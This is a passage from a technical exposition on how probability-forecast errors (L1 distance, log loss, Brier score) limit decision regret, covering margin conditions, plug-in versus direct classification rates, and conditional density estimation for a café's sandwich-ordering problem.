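If the decision problem may differ between patients, we can choose the worst one for each kind of patient, and the average maximum regret lies between half the L1 error and the whole of it. The worst case requires each patient's threshold to be close to that patient's forecast, as happens when someone sets prices from the forecast. Suppose an insurer offers each patient a policy that pays 1 on death, at a premium equal to the published risk. Patients who trust the forecast are indifferent, so some will decline a policy worth more than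 its price and others will buy one worth less. If everyone chooses wrongly, their average regret is the average of |η̂(x) − η(x)|, or half the L1 error.

If everyone faces the same decision problem, the bound may be very loose. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event (2025)* considers a choice between two treatments in which the regret from choosing the wrong one equals the distance from the true probability to the threshold. Patients whose forecasts fall on the same side of the threshold as their true probabilities add nothing to the average regret.

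For example, suppose true risks are spread evenly from 5% to 95%, and each forecast is equally likely to be 5 percentage points too high or too low. The L1 error is 0.1. If the decision problem can vary with x, the average regret can reach about 0.07. If everyone has a threshold of 50% and the highest possible stakes, s = 2, only patients with risks between 45% and 55% can receive the wrong treatment. About one patient in eighteen does, with an average regret of 0.05, so the average regret over all patients is about 0.003.

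A single problem can still come close to the bound when most patients have risks near its threshold. If everyone's true risk is 55% and every forecast is 49%, a user with a threshold of 50% and stakes of 2 loses 0.1 on every patient, and the L1 error is 0.12. The gap between regret and L1 error therefore depends on where the risks lie, which the forecaster cannot control.

### How much data it takes to protect unknown users

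The L1 error of the best method falls as n^(−β/(2β+d)) in the worst case. When the decision problem may vary with x, maximum regret is always within a factor of 2 of the L1 error, so it falls at the same rate. A forecaster who serves users with unknown aims therefore faces the full curse of dimensionality.

The same slow rate holds for a single user with a 50% threshold, whom we choose before seeing any data, if the true η is one of the functions with hidden bumps and dents around 0.5. The rate is therefore not caused by allowing users to be chosen after the forecast. In a cell where the data cannot show whether η has a bump or a dent, any method puts her on the wrong side of the threshold about half the time. Each such error loses her twice the bump's height, so her average loss in that cell is about the height itself.

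With two features and L = 1, the 40,000 cases that guarantee an average error of at most 0.1 guarantee only that regret is at most 0.2. Guaranteeing regret of at most 0.1 takes 640,000 cases. With ten features, that guarantee takes about 2.3 × 10^17 cases, or more than 10^14 even with the tighter estimate of the bias.

With a million cases and ten features, the best method's average error for the worst η is between 0.012 and 0.27, so its average maximum regret is between 0.012 and 0.54. A forecast with maximum regret near 0.012 would be useful to almost everyone, but one near 0.54 would guarantee very little.

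### From log loss to regret

Many forecasting methods do not minimise the L1 error directly. They minimise the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. The excess log loss, meaning the expected log loss of q minus that of the true p, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from p to q, or KL for short. Pinsker's inequality converts it into an L1 distance:

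L1 ≤ √(2 × KL).

*Generalized Pinsker Inequality for Bregman Divergences of Negative Tsallis Entropies* (Beretta, Cesari and Colomboni, 2026) derives the inequality and shows that its constant is the best possible. Combined with the regret bound, the inequality implies that regret is at most √0.02, or about 0.14, when the excess log loss is 0.01. The same conversion works for log loss and regret averaged over patients, because the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average.

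The maximum regret can reach 0.14 with an excess log loss of just under 0.01, as it does when the forecast is 50% and the true probability is 57%. The same excess does much less harm for rare events. With a forecast of 1%, it corresponds to a true probability of about 2.7% and a maximum regret of 0.017.

The excess Brier score gives a similar guarantee for yes-or-no events. It equals (p − q)², so regret is at most twice its square root. With many outcomes, however, the guarantee gets worse. The corresponding inequality is

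L1 ≤ √(K × Σ (p(y) − q(y))²),

where K is the number of outcomes. Suppose a forecast gives each of 100 outcomes a probability of 1%, when in truth fifty of them have a probability of 2% and the other fifty are impossible. The sum of squares is only 0.01. Yet a user who has to guess which half the outcome will be in is indifferent under the forecast, and if she picks the impossible half she gets 0 instead of 1. The excess log loss is 0.69, which correctly indicates a bad forecast.

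Beretta and colleagues work out the best constant for the Tsallis losses, a family indexed by α that includes the log loss (α = 1) and, up to a constant factor, the Brier score (α = 2). For α up to 1, the guarantee does not depend on the number of outcomes. For α between 1 and 2, it weakens as outcomes are added. For α above 2 and three or more outcomes, a small excess loss places no uniform limit on the L1 distance.

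Each of these conversions requires the excess loss, but the forecaster sees only the total loss. If a rival's forecasts have an average log loss 0.01 lower than hers, her expected excess loss is probably at least about 0.01, but it may be far larger.

### Every yes-or-no decision problem is a scoring rule

The log loss and the Brier score are proper scoring rules. A scoring rule scores a forecast based on the outcome, and it is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes.

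Scoring a forecaster by the utility that the user gets from acting on the forecast turns any decision problem into a proper scoring rule. If the forecaster believes p but reports q, the user may switch to an action that is worse under p, but never to a better one. Honest reporting is therefore optimal, and when the truth is p, the expected score lost by reporting q equals the user's regret.

Conversely, any bounded proper scoring rule defines a decision problem in which each possible report is an action and its score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is its utility. The best action for someone who believes p is to report p. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) states this equivalence for yes-or-no outcomes. The paper studies how to base decisions on predictors of sequences, and it measures regret against the best single action in hindsight.

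The rules have a common form on a graph of expected utility against the probability of the event. Each action gives a straight line, and the highest line at each probability is the best the user can achieve. With two actions, the highest lines form a V, possibly tilted, with its corner at the threshold, where the slope changes by the stakes s. More actions, such as several doses of a drug, give more corners. A line's slope is the difference between two utilities, so it lies between −1 and 1, and the changes at all the corners add up to at most 2.

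A user with many actions is therefore equivalent to several threshold users whose stakes add up to at most 2, and her regret is the sum of theirs. The bound in the earlier example thus holds for users with any number of actions. When forecasts are off by 5 percentage points and the same problem applies to everyone, no user can lose more than about 0.003 on average.

Common scoring rules correspond to particular mixtures of threshold users. The excess Brier score is twice the average regret of users with stakes of 1 whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The log loss weights a user with threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. This weight grows without limit as c approaches 0, which is why the log loss is infinite if the event happens after a forecast of zero.

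Because each rule averages over users, forecasts can score well and still serve one user badly. *U-Calibration* (2023) shows that optimizing forecasts for a single rule, such as the Brier score, cannot guarantee low regret for all users, where regret is the extra loss compared with the best fixed action. Suppose that in half of the cases the event is certain and the forecast is 100%, while in the other half the true probability is 70% and the forecast is 50%. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.125, slightly better than the 0.1275 from always forecasting the overall frequency of 85%. But a user who acts only when the forecast is above 60% wrongly fails to act in the second half of the cases, and would do better to ignore the forecasts and always act.

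This is consistent with the guarantee from the excess Brier score, which compares the forecast with the true probabilities. A forecast can do better than always predicting the overall frequency and still be far from those probabilities. The paper addresses this by measuring the largest regret over all bounded scoring rules, which is related to calibration.

For yes-or-no events, checking a forecast for threshold users is enough to check it for all users. According to Mohri and colleagues, the decomposition into V-shaped rules does not extend to four or more possible outcomes, so a forecaster of five disease stages, for example, has no equally simple list of users to check.

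### Stakes and rare disasters

The inequality assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1. If they range over an interval of length M instead, every difference D can be M times as large, and

regret ≤ M × L1 distance.

The largest loss in Györfi's lemma has the same role. The limit depends on the largest difference in loss between the two actions, so it may be much lower for a particular user than M suggests. The first doctor's drug changes a patient's chance of survival by at most 0.23, whether or not the patient would have died without it. With an L1 distance of 0.12, the doctor can lose at most 0.23 × 0.12, or about 0.028.

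When M has no limit, a small L1 distance does not limit regret. Suppose an engineer can spend 1 unit to reinforce a dam and remove the risk of failure in the coming year. Her records cover 1,000 similar dam-years with no failures, so she estimates a probability of zero. If the true probability is 0.001, a record this long would show no failures 37% of the time. The L1 distance between her forecast and the true distribution is only 0.002.

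If the forecast is zero, she will not pay for reinforcement, whatever a failure would cost. If a failure would cost 50,000 units, her expected loss is 50 and her regret is 49. If it would cost ten million, her regret is 9,999. Any forecast of zero for a possible event allows regret to grow without limit as the potential loss increases, however small the true probability is.

For decisions like this one, the ratio of the truth to the forecast matters more than the difference. Suppose the forecast understates the true risk p by at most a factor r, so it is at least p/r. The engineer declines to reinforce only if the forecast times the cost of failure is less than the cost of the precaution, which is 1 unit. Her true expected loss is then below r units, so her regret is at most r − 1. If the forecast is too high, she may pay for a precaution she did not need, which costs her at most 1 unit.

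A forecast of 0.00001 would thus limit her regret to 99 units, and a forecast of 0.0005 would limit it to 1. To make a forecast as accurate as the second, she needs a record that contains several failures. In 10,000 dam-years she would expect about ten, and the observed frequency would be less than half the true probability only about 3% of the time.

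## One known decision threshold: when regret is much smaller than estimation error

Regret can be far smaller than the L1 error when the forecaster serves a single user and knows her threshold. Suppose one feature, x, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The true probability of the event is η(x) = x, and the estimate is 0.1 too high everywhere, capped at 1. The L1 error is then about 0.2. The user guesses whether the event will happen and gets 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise, so her threshold is 1/2.

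The estimation error changes her guess only when x is between 0.4 and 0.5, where the estimate is above 1/2 and the truth is below it. In these cases her regret is 2 × (0.5 − x), which averages 0.1. They make up a tenth of all cases, so her overall regret is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

If the estimate is too high by ε instead of 0.1, a share ε of cases fall on the wrong side and the average loss in those cases is ε, so the regret is ε². Halving the error cuts the regret to a quarter. *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith, 2026) proves that regret also shrinks with the square of a small error in many decisions with more than two options, such as when to charge and discharge a battery. Here too, an error of size ε can change the choice only in cases within about ε of a boundary between options, and the resulting loss is about ε. In simulations with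 three differently shaped sets of options, the fitted exponents of regret against error were between 1.98 and 2.02.

This result requires the errors to vary smoothly from case to case. Errors concentrated near the threshold cause more regret for their size. Suppose the estimate is exactly right everywhere except between 0.4 and 0.5, where it is just above 0.5. The user makes the same mistakes as before and her regret is again 0.01, but the L1 error is now only 0.01, so her regret reaches the upper bound in the general regret inequality.

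### Why poor estimates can give good decisions

Friedman used the same fact to explain why crude methods often estimate probabilities badly yet guess outcomes about as well as sophisticated ones. He argued that bias and variance affect decisions differently from how they affect squared error.

Take a patient whose true risk is 90%, a threshold of 50%, and two ways of estimating the risk:

- Copy the outcome of one past patient with the same features. The estimate is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, so it has no bias. Its expected squared error is 0.09, and it falls on the wrong side of the threshold 10% of the time.
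- Average over so many dissimilar patients that the estimate centres on 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Its expected squared error is 0.3² + 0.05², or about 0.093, but it falls on the wrong side only about 2% of the time.

The second method has a very large bias that does not harm its decisions, because the average estimate is on the correct side of the threshold. Reducing the variance further would remove the remaining mistakes. If the average estimate were on the wrong side, reducing the variance would make the wrong decision more likely. Friedman calls this distinction "boundary bias".

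He tested the idea with 20 features, where the event happened exactly when one particular feature was above its midpoint. He estimated each probability by averaging the outcomes of the most similar past cases. As the sample grew from 100 to 12,800, the average squared error of the probabilities only halved, from 0.165 to 0.083, but the share of wrong guesses fell from 16.5% to 1.3%.

With 12,800 cases, the best number of neighbours was 17 for estimating the probabilities and 7,953 for guessing. Only about 6,400 of the cases had the event, so an average over 7,953 neighbours always lies between roughly 0.2 and 0.8. A user with a threshold of 90% would never act on these forecasts, even though the true probabilities were all 0 or 1 and the event was certain in about half of the cases.

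Heavy averaging worked here because it pulled every estimate towards the overall frequency of the event, which was equal to the threshold. When Friedman made the event happen in three quarters of cases, the averages moved towards 0.75, and many estimates crossed the threshold in the wrong direction. Even with 12,800 cases, 10.5% of guesses were wrong. Subtracting 0.25 from every estimate reduced this to 1.6%. But in another simulation the best correction was 0.05 or less, and subtracting 0.25 was worse than doing nothing. The forecaster has to try several corrections on cases she has set aside to find the right one.

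If 30% of patients died, averaging over dissimilar patients would push the estimates for low-risk patients above 8%. A doctor with an 8% threshold would then give the drug to people it harms on balance.

### The margin condition

Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi proved that, for any fixed η, regret at a threshold of 1/2 becomes negligible compared with the root-mean-square error of the estimate, if that error goes to zero as the data grow. Yang compares this theorem with his worst-case result, that guessing the outcome can be as hard as estimating its probability. The theorem does not cover the worst case because the worst-case η can change with the sample size. However large the sample, some η in the class puts most patients so close to the threshold that which side they are on cannot be determined from the data.

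A guarantee of smaller regret therefore needs a limit on the number of close calls. The margin condition sets one. For some constants C₀ and α, and every t > 0,

share of cases with 0 < |η(x) − 1/2| ≤ t is at most C₀ × t^α.

The condition excludes cases where η(x) is exactly 1/2, because either action is equally good there. With α = 0, any number of cases can be close to the threshold. In the opening example, the share of cases within t of the threshold is 2t, so α = 1 and C₀ = 2. If instead η(x) = 1/2 + 4(x − 1/2)³, the probability still rises from 0 to 1 but is nearly flat in the middle, and α is 1/3. About 27% of cases then have probabilities within one percentage point of the threshold, compared with 2% in the opening example.

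Audibert and Tsybakov derive a bound on regret from this condition. Let ε be the largest error of the estimate for any patient.

1. A decision is wrong only if the estimate and the truth are on opposite sides of the threshold, so the truth must be within ε of it.
2. Each wrong decision costs 2 × |η(x) − 1/2|, which is at most 2ε.
3. At most a share C₀ε^α of patients have a true probability that close to the threshold.

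Multiplying the share by the cost gives

regret ≤ 2C₀ × ε^(1+α).

In the opening example the bound is 4 × 0.1² = 0.04, four times the actual regret. It counts patients on both sides of the threshold, although the estimate misclassifies patients on only one side, and it assigns every mistake the maximum loss.

The bound applies only when the largest error is small. If we know only the mean squared error, the same condition gives regret of at most a constant times (mean squared error)^((1+α)/(2+α)). This bound is weaker, since with α = 1 it scales with the 4/3 power of the root-mean-square error instead of its square. Misplaced estimates like those between 0.4 and 0.5 show that the exponent cannot be improved in this case. If they cover an interval of width δ, the mean squared error is δ³/3 and the regret is δ².

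### How fast regret falls with more data

Stone's rate for the largest error, (log n/n)^(β/(2β+d)), can go straight into the bound on regret. Audibert and Tsybakov remove the logarithm with a more careful argument. They use a local polynomial estimate whose error at any one point is very unlikely to be much larger than δ = n^(−β/(2β+d)). They then sort patients by the distance of their true probability from the threshold: up to δ, from δ to 2δ, from 2δ to 4δ, and so on. Each group may hold 2^α times as many patients as the one before, and each mistake in it may cost twice as much, but the probability of a mistake falls far faster than these grow. Nearly all the regret comes from the patients closest to the threshold, so it is of order δ^(1+α), or

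n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)).

*Minimax convergence rates of a binary plug-in type classification procedure* (2026) uses a similar split between cases near and far from the threshold to classify entire random paths.

The theorem assumes that the density of the features is bounded below, so that no part of the region where patients occur is nearly empty. No other method can then have a better rate, provided αβ ≤ d. The proof uses cells of width h with bumps and dents of height about h^β, whose signs cannot be determined from the data. The margin condition now allows only a share of about h^(αβ) of patients to be in such cells. For everyone else η is exactly 1/2, so neither decision adds regret. The total regret is about h^(αβ) × h^β, which gives the same rate.

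If the density can be close to zero in places, the best rate is

n^(−(1+α)β/((2+α)β+d)),

which is slower whenever α is above 0. The close calls can now be spread thinly over many cells, each with few past patients, and fewer patients can hide a taller bump.

The table shows how many times more data it takes to cut the worst-case regret to a tenth when β = 1.

| Features | α = 0 | α = 1, density bounded below | α = 1, no lower bound on density |
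|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 | 320 |
| 5 | 10^7 | 3,200 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 10^12 | 10^6 | 3.2 × 10^6 |
| 20 | 10^22 | 10^11 | 3.2 × 10^11 |

With α = 1 and a density bounded below, the multiplier is the square root of its value with α = 0. Each extra feature therefore multiplies it by about 3.2 instead of 10, so it still grows exponentially with the number of features.

The total number of cases needed also falls. Suppose there are ten evenly spread features and L = 1, and at most 1% of patients have risks in any interval one percentage point wide near the 50% threshold. With five bands per feature and 100 patients per cell, the bias is at most 0.2. The bias alone can cause a regret of at most 0.08, and noise raises this bound to just under 0.1. This takes about a billion patients, compared with about 2.3 × 10^17 to guarantee the same regret to users with unknown aims by the same method.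 A billion is less than the world's population, but it is still far more records than any hospital has.

### Why close calls are unavoidable

A larger α would help more, but α is at most 1 if some patients' probabilities are above the threshold, others are below it, and patients fill the space in between. With one feature and a slope of at most L, η can rise from 1/2 to 1/2 + t only over a distance of at least t/L. All the patients in that interval are close calls, so their share is at least proportional to t, and α is at most 1. With more features, η crosses the threshold along a surface instead of at a point. The close calls fill a layer around the surface whose thickness is at least proportional to t, so the limit is again 1.

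For β below 1, η can change more abruptly, and the limit is 1/β. Audibert and Tsybakov's 2005 preprint, *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers under the margin condition*, proves both limits by drawing many separate paths from a point below the threshold to a point above it. Every path must contain points where η is close to the threshold, and so must the area around it.

Regret therefore cannot fall faster than 1/n when η crosses the threshold among the patients, but faster rates are possible if η only touches it. For example, if η(x) = 1/2 − C‖x‖², where ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre of a ball in which patients are evenly spread, then α = d/2. Here the event is never more likely than not, so a user who always guesses "no" has no regret and does not need a forecast.

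The value α = 1 is also typical in that it gives the rate for regret averaged over thresholds. For users with stakes of 1 and evenly spread thresholds, average regret is half the mean squared error, with no margin condition. The best estimator's squared error falls at worst like n^(−2β/(2β+d)), which is the rate for α = 1. The much slower rate for α = 0 applies when unusually many patients have η close to the threshold.

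### A clear gap around the threshold

The most favourable case is a gap, where no patient's true probability is within some distance t₀ of the threshold except exactly at it. Errors smaller than t₀ then cause no regret, so Audibert and Tsybakov can bound the regret by the probability that the error for a patient exceeds t₀. The forecaster can keep the cell width fixed as the data grow, provided it is small enough to keep the bias well below t₀. Additional patients then reduce only the noise. The probability of a large average error in a cell falls exponentially with the number of patients in it, so the regret falls exponentially with n.

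Suppose there are ten features and L = 1, and patients are evenly spread except that none has a first feature between 0.3 and 0.7. Risk is at most 30% for patients below this range and at least 70% for those above it. With three bands per feature, patients occupy 39,366 cells, and a million records put about 25 patients in each. The majority outcome in a cell is misleading at most about 2% of the time, and a wrong decision there has a regret of 0.4, so the average regret is at most about 0.01. Another million records would cut it to about 0.001.

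The number of features still matters because it determines the number of cells. With twenty features, 25 patients per cell would require about 58 billion records. *Super-fast Rates of Convergence for Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) proves fast convergence rates under a gap condition for neural networks fitted by squared error.

A gap is a strong assumption. If η changes gradually and there are patients on both sides of the threshold, the two groups must be separated by a region with no patients, for instance none of intermediate age or blood pressure. A gap helps only once it is larger than the errors. If the threshold is 50%, the true risks are all 55% and the forecasts are all 49%, every decision is wrong despite the gap.

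### Whether to estimate probabilities at all

If a decision depends only on which side of a threshold the probability falls, estimating the probability itself may seem wasteful. The statistician Vladimir Vapnik advised against solving a harder problem as a step towards an easier one. He and Alexey Chervonenkis studied direct error minimisation, or empirical risk minimisation, which takes a set of candidate decision rules and picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes on past cases.

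This approach is appealing because its guarantee does not depend on the number of features. With 1,000 candidate rules and 10,000 records, there is a 95% chance that every rule's error rate on the records is within 2.3 percentage points of its true error rate. The chosen rule is then at most 4.6 points worse than the best candidate. With a million candidates, the 2.3 points rise only to 3.0. Both margins shrink like n^(−1/2) as the number of records n grows.

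But the best rule in the set may still be bad, and a set large enough to contain a good one may be enormous. If the forecaster divides each of ten features into three bands and allows any combination of decisions in the 59,049 cells, there are 2^59,049 candidate rules. With a million records, the same calculation guarantees only that each rule's measured error rate is within 14 percentage points of its true error rate.

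The general theorem deals with this by assuming that the boundary between the two decisions is simple. A number ρ measures the complexity of the possible boundaries, and the rate is n^(−1/2) for any ρ below 1. For boundaries with γ bounded derivatives, ρ is usually (d − 1)/γ. The rate does not depend on the dimension d, but with ten features the boundary needs more than nine bounded derivatives to keep ρ below 1.

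The known worst-case rate for plug-in decisions was the slower n^(−β/(2β+d)). According to *Optimal rates for plug-in estimators of density level sets*, most earlier theoretical work supported the belief that direct methods were better.

Audibert and Tsybakov replied that the comparison is "not quite legitimate", because one rate assumes that η is smooth and the other that the boundary is simple, and neither assumption implies the other. If the risk is 10% on one side of a straight line and 90% on the other, the boundary is simple but η jumps. If η has tiny bumps and dents around 1/2, it can be very smooth while its boundary separates thousands of small regions. Yang's lower bound holds for every method, so direct minimisation cannot reach n^(−1/2) either if all we know is that η is smooth.

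They also showed that plug-in decisions can beat n^(−1/2) under the margin condition, when αβ is larger than d/2. If there is a gap between η and the threshold, plug-in decisions have exponentially small regret, while direct methods under boundary assumptions still cannot beat (log n)/n. Estimating probabilities is therefore not inherently inferior, but these results help little when there are many features. If η crosses the threshold, so that α is at most 1, beating n^(−1/2) with ten features requires β above 5. With ten features, β = 1 and α = 1, the rate is only n^(−1/6).

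Audibert and Tsybakov conclude that the type of assumption matters more than the type of method. To support this, they built a hybrid method that picks, from a grid of candidate functions η, the one whose decisions make the fewest mistakes on the sample. This method achieves the best possible rate when the density has no lower bound.

Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, made a fairer comparison by giving both approaches the same family of candidate functions. The family contained the true function and had a fixed number of unknown parameters, such as the coefficients of a linear formula. Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret is of order n^(−(1+α)/2) for plug-in decisions and n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)) for direct minimisation. With α = 1, cutting regret to a tenth takes 10 times as much data for the plug-in method and about 32 times as much for direct minimisation.

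Their simplest example shows why. The outcome is x plus noise that averages zero, and the forecaster knows this except for a possible shift θ. The plug-in method uses every outcome to estimate θ. The direct method compares only the decisions that different values of θ imply, so it cannot distinguish two values that lie between the same two neighbouring data points. In simulations with n cases, for n between 32 and 2,048, the regret of the plug-in method fell like n^(−1.02) and that of the direct method like n^(−0.67).

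The advantage can reverse when the fitted family does not contain the true η. Suppose η(x) = x², with x uniform between 0 and 1, and the forecaster fits a straight line. With unlimited data, the least-squares line is x − 1/6, which crosses 1/2 at x = 0.667 instead of the correct 0.707, leaving a regret of about 0.002. Direct minimisation would choose a line that crosses at 0.707 and has no regret.

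Hu and colleagues found this reversal in a simulated routing problem with 40 road segments whose travel costs depended on five features. When they fitted a model of the correct form, the plug-in method did better than a method that takes the decision into account during fitting. When they fitted a linear model that was too simple, the second method did better, although its regret could still be high. With a flexible model, the plug-in method did better again, and nearly as well as with the correct form. They approximated direct minimisation because the exact minimum was too hard to compute.

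More recent work mostly agrees on when each approach works better. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) shows that fitting for the decision reduces the two largest terms of the regret when the model is wrong, while the traditional approach can be better when the model is nearly right. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) uses the margin condition to get faster rates for rules that choose treatments directly.

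Other researchers combine the two approaches by estimating first but concentrating on the errors that affect decisions. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) shows that, under regularity conditions, the adjustment that most reduces regret is the usual adjustment for squared error with the parts irrelevant to the decision removed. Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues used a similar idea to plan the use of a battery with a fixed number of simulated electricity prices. They put most of the simulations where errors could change the plan, and regret was 30.8% lower than with an even split.

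All these gains depend on knowing the decision in advance. If a patient's threshold is 16% instead of 8%, a doctor with an estimated probability can compare it with the new threshold, but a doctor with a rule fitted directly for 8% has to fit a new one to the records.

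## Estimating the whole distribution of a numerical outcome

A doctor deciding whether to give a drug needs one probability for each patient, but a shop deciding how much to stock needs the probability of every level of demand. Suppose a café buys sandwiches for $2 each in the morning, sells them for $8 and throws away the leftovers at night. One more sandwich earns $6 if a customer wants it and loses $2 if nobody does. The café should therefore add sandwiches until the probability that demand is no higher than its stock reaches 6/(6 + 2), or 75%. This stock level is the 75% quantile of demand. If the café sold sandwiches for $4, it would need the 50% quantile instead.

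The café knows five features of each day, such as the temperature and a rival's price, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. We treat demand, which runs from 0 to 100 sandwiches, as a continuous quantity y and rescale it in the same way. The café's forecast for a day with features x is then a conditional density f(y | x). The area under this curve between two levels of demand is the probability that demand falls between them.

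### The error and the estimator

Li, Neykov and Balakrishnan (2021), in *Minimax Optimal Conditional Density Estimation under Total Variation Smoothness*, found the best possible rate for this problem. (They write X for the outcome and Z for the features.) Their loss is the L1 error, with an integral in place of the sum over outcomes:

average over x of ∫ |f̂(y | x) − f(y | x)| dy.

The general regret inequality also applies here, so the L1 error limits the average loss of every user whose utilities lie between 0 and 1. It also doesn't depend on the units. If the café counted sandwiches in dozens, the L1 error would stay the same, but the integrated squared error would be twelve times as large.

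Their estimator extends cell averaging:

1. Cut the range of each feature into m bands, which gives m^d_feat cells, where d_feat is the number of features.
2. For a new day, take the past days in the same cell.
3. Replace each past demand with a hump of width h and area 1, and average the humps.

Let β now measure how smooth the density is in the outcome, and let γ measure how smoothly it changes with the features. More exactly, the L1 distance between the demand distributions of two days is at most a constant times the distance between their features, raised to the power γ. With d_out outcomes, the error is then at most a constant times

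(1/m)^γ + h^β + √(m^d_feat / (n h^d_out)).

The first term is the bias from mixing days that are not alike, and the second is the blur that the humps add. The third is the noise. A cell holds about n/m^d_feat days, but on only a share of about h of them is demand close to any given level, so the effective sample is smaller than for a yes-or-no event. Making the three terms equal gives

n^(−1/(d_out/β + d_feat/γ + 2)).

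No method has a better rate. The proof again uses bumps and dents whose signs no method can determine from the data, this time on a grid over outcomes and features together.

The guarantee for the estimator holds for any distribution of the features. An older approach, which divides an estimate of the joint density of features and outcome by an estimate of the density of the features, typically needs both densities to be smooth. For β above 2, the kernels must take some negative values, which can make the estimated density negative. In that case, Li and colleagues set the negative parts to zero and rescale the rest.

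### Why γ cannot exceed 1

Suppose γ were 1.5, and take two days whose features are a distance of 1 apart. We can go from one to the other in 100 equal steps. Each step changes the distribution of demand by at most a constant times (1/100)^1.5, or 0.001, so the total change is at most 0.1 times the constant. With 10,000 steps the bound is 0.01 times the constant, and it goes to zero as we add more steps. The two days must therefore have the same distribution, so the features have no effect on demand.

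We can still assume stronger smoothness in the features, but we have to state it through derivatives, as for η. Tang and Yang (2025) do this in *Minimax Optimal Rates for Regression on Manifolds and Distributions* and get the same formula, with the new smoothness in place of γ.

### What the numerical outcome adds to the cost

For the café, d_out = 1 and d_feat = 5. If β = 2 and γ = 1, the error falls like n^(−1/7.5). To halve it, the café has to

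- halve the width of the feature bands, which multiplies the number of cells by 32;
- make the humps narrower by a factor of √2, which leaves fewer days near each level of demand;
- halve the noise, which takes 4 times the data.

Together this takes 32 × √2 × 4, or about 181, times the data. The factor of √2 comes from narrowing the humps, so a yes-or-no event, which has none, takes 128 times the data. That factor is the same for any number of features, so most of the increase comes from the features.

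Estimating the joint distribution of several outcomes takes more data. If the café wanted the joint distribution of demand for ten products, the factor of √2 would become 32, the same as for five additional features. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) avoids this increase by reducing the outcome to a single score and applying the estimator of Li and colleagues to that score.

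### Why smoothness in the outcome is not enough

Li and colleagues prove that no sample size is large enough to learn a smooth density of demand without any assumption about the features. Suppose the density is 2y on busy days and 2 − 2y on quiet days. Both are straight lines, so they are as smooth as a density can be. Suppose also that the features are divided into far more tiny cells than there are past days, and that a coin toss for each cell decides whether its days are busy or quiet.

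Almost no two past days share a cell, so the café has at most one recorded demand from nearly every cell. Busy and quiet days average out to a uniform distribution, so the records look as if the features had no effect. A new day will almost certainly fall in an empty cell. The two densities are an L1 distance of 1 apart, so any forecast for that day has an error of at least 0.5, averaged over the coin toss. The theorem's lower bound is much smaller, 1/36 for one outcome with β above 1, but either bound means that more data cannot bring the error to zero.

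The cost to the café is smaller than an error of 0.5 suggests. The café's best response is to order 75 sandwiches every day, which earns about $225 a day on average. If it could tell busy days from quiet ones, it would earn about $240. Data from more past days would not close this $15 gap, no matter how many days were included.

With continuous features, no two cases are exactly alike, which is the same obstacle as for a yes-or-no event whose probability can change arbitrarily fast.

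### Outcomes with several categories

When the outcome is one of k categories, no humps are needed. The café reports how often each category occurred in the cell. If the cell holds N days, the frequency of a category with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). Adding these up over the categories gives at most √((k − 1)/N), so the bound on the L1 error is a constant times 1/m plus

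√((k − 1) m^d_feat / n).

The sample size n appears only in the ratio n/(k − 1), so eleven categories require ten times as much data as two, for any number of features.

Treating each of the 101 possible levels of demand as a separate category would take 100 times as much data as a yes-or-no event. With five features and L = 1, the earlier guarantee for a yes-or-no event (an average error of 0.1, or an L1 error of 0.2) required 160 million cases, so guaranteeing the same L1 error across 101 levels would require 16 billion. Humps of width 0.1 pool neighbouring levels, which reduces the 101 categories to about ten.

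These figures assume that the distribution as a whole changes no faster with the features when there are more categories. If the limit on the slope applies to each category separately, the total change can grow with k, so the cells have to be smaller. Going from two to four categories with five features could then take 3 × 32 = 96 times the data, instead of 3 times.

### One price or every price

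A café that will always charge $8 could estimate the 75% quantile of demand directly. Operations researchers call the choice of how much to order the newsvendor problem. In *From Contextual Data to Newsvendor Decisions*, Besbes, Ma and Mouchtaki (2023) point out that the cost of a wrong order is the loss that statisticians use to estimate quantiles. The café loses $6 for each sandwich too few and $2 for each one too many. If a cell contains 19 past days, the order that would have cost least over those days is the 15th lowest demand.

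The same list also gives the best order at any other price, such as the 10th lowest demand at $4. With cell averaging, forecasting for every price takes no more data than forecasting for one, because the café needs only cumulative probabilities, the chances that demand is at most y. Whether demand is at most a given y is a yes-or-no event, so the error falls like n^(−1/7) instead of n^(−1/7.5), and the café does not need to estimate the humps.

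We can also bound the café's regret directly. Suppose it orders too few sandwiches. Each missing sandwich costs it $8 times the gap between 75% and the true probability that demand is no higher than that level. The forecast put that probability at 75% or more, so the gap is at most the forecast's error there. The same argument works for orders that are too large, and therefore

regret ≤ $8 × the area between the true and the forecast cumulative curves.

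The area between the estimated and true cumulative distribution functions is called the Wasserstein-1 distance. For one outcome with β = 2 and five features with γ = 1, Tang and Yang's formula gives n^(−1/7) as the best rate in this distance, the same as for ordinary regression. Estimating the full density is worth the extra data only for users who depend on finer detail, such as one who earns a bonus if demand lands between 70 and 72.

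For a single known price, regret usually falls faster than the forecast error. If the density of demand near the 75% quantile is neither close to zero nor very high, regret is roughly proportional to the square of the error in the order. The table shows this for the café.

| What should halve | Rate | Growth in n |
|---|---|---|
| L1 error of the whole density | n^(−1/7.5) | 181 times |
| Error in the 75% quantile | n^(−1/7) | 128 times |
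| Regret at one price, demand well spread near the quantile | n^(−2/7) | 11 times |
| Regret at one price, worst case | n^(−1/7) | 128 times |

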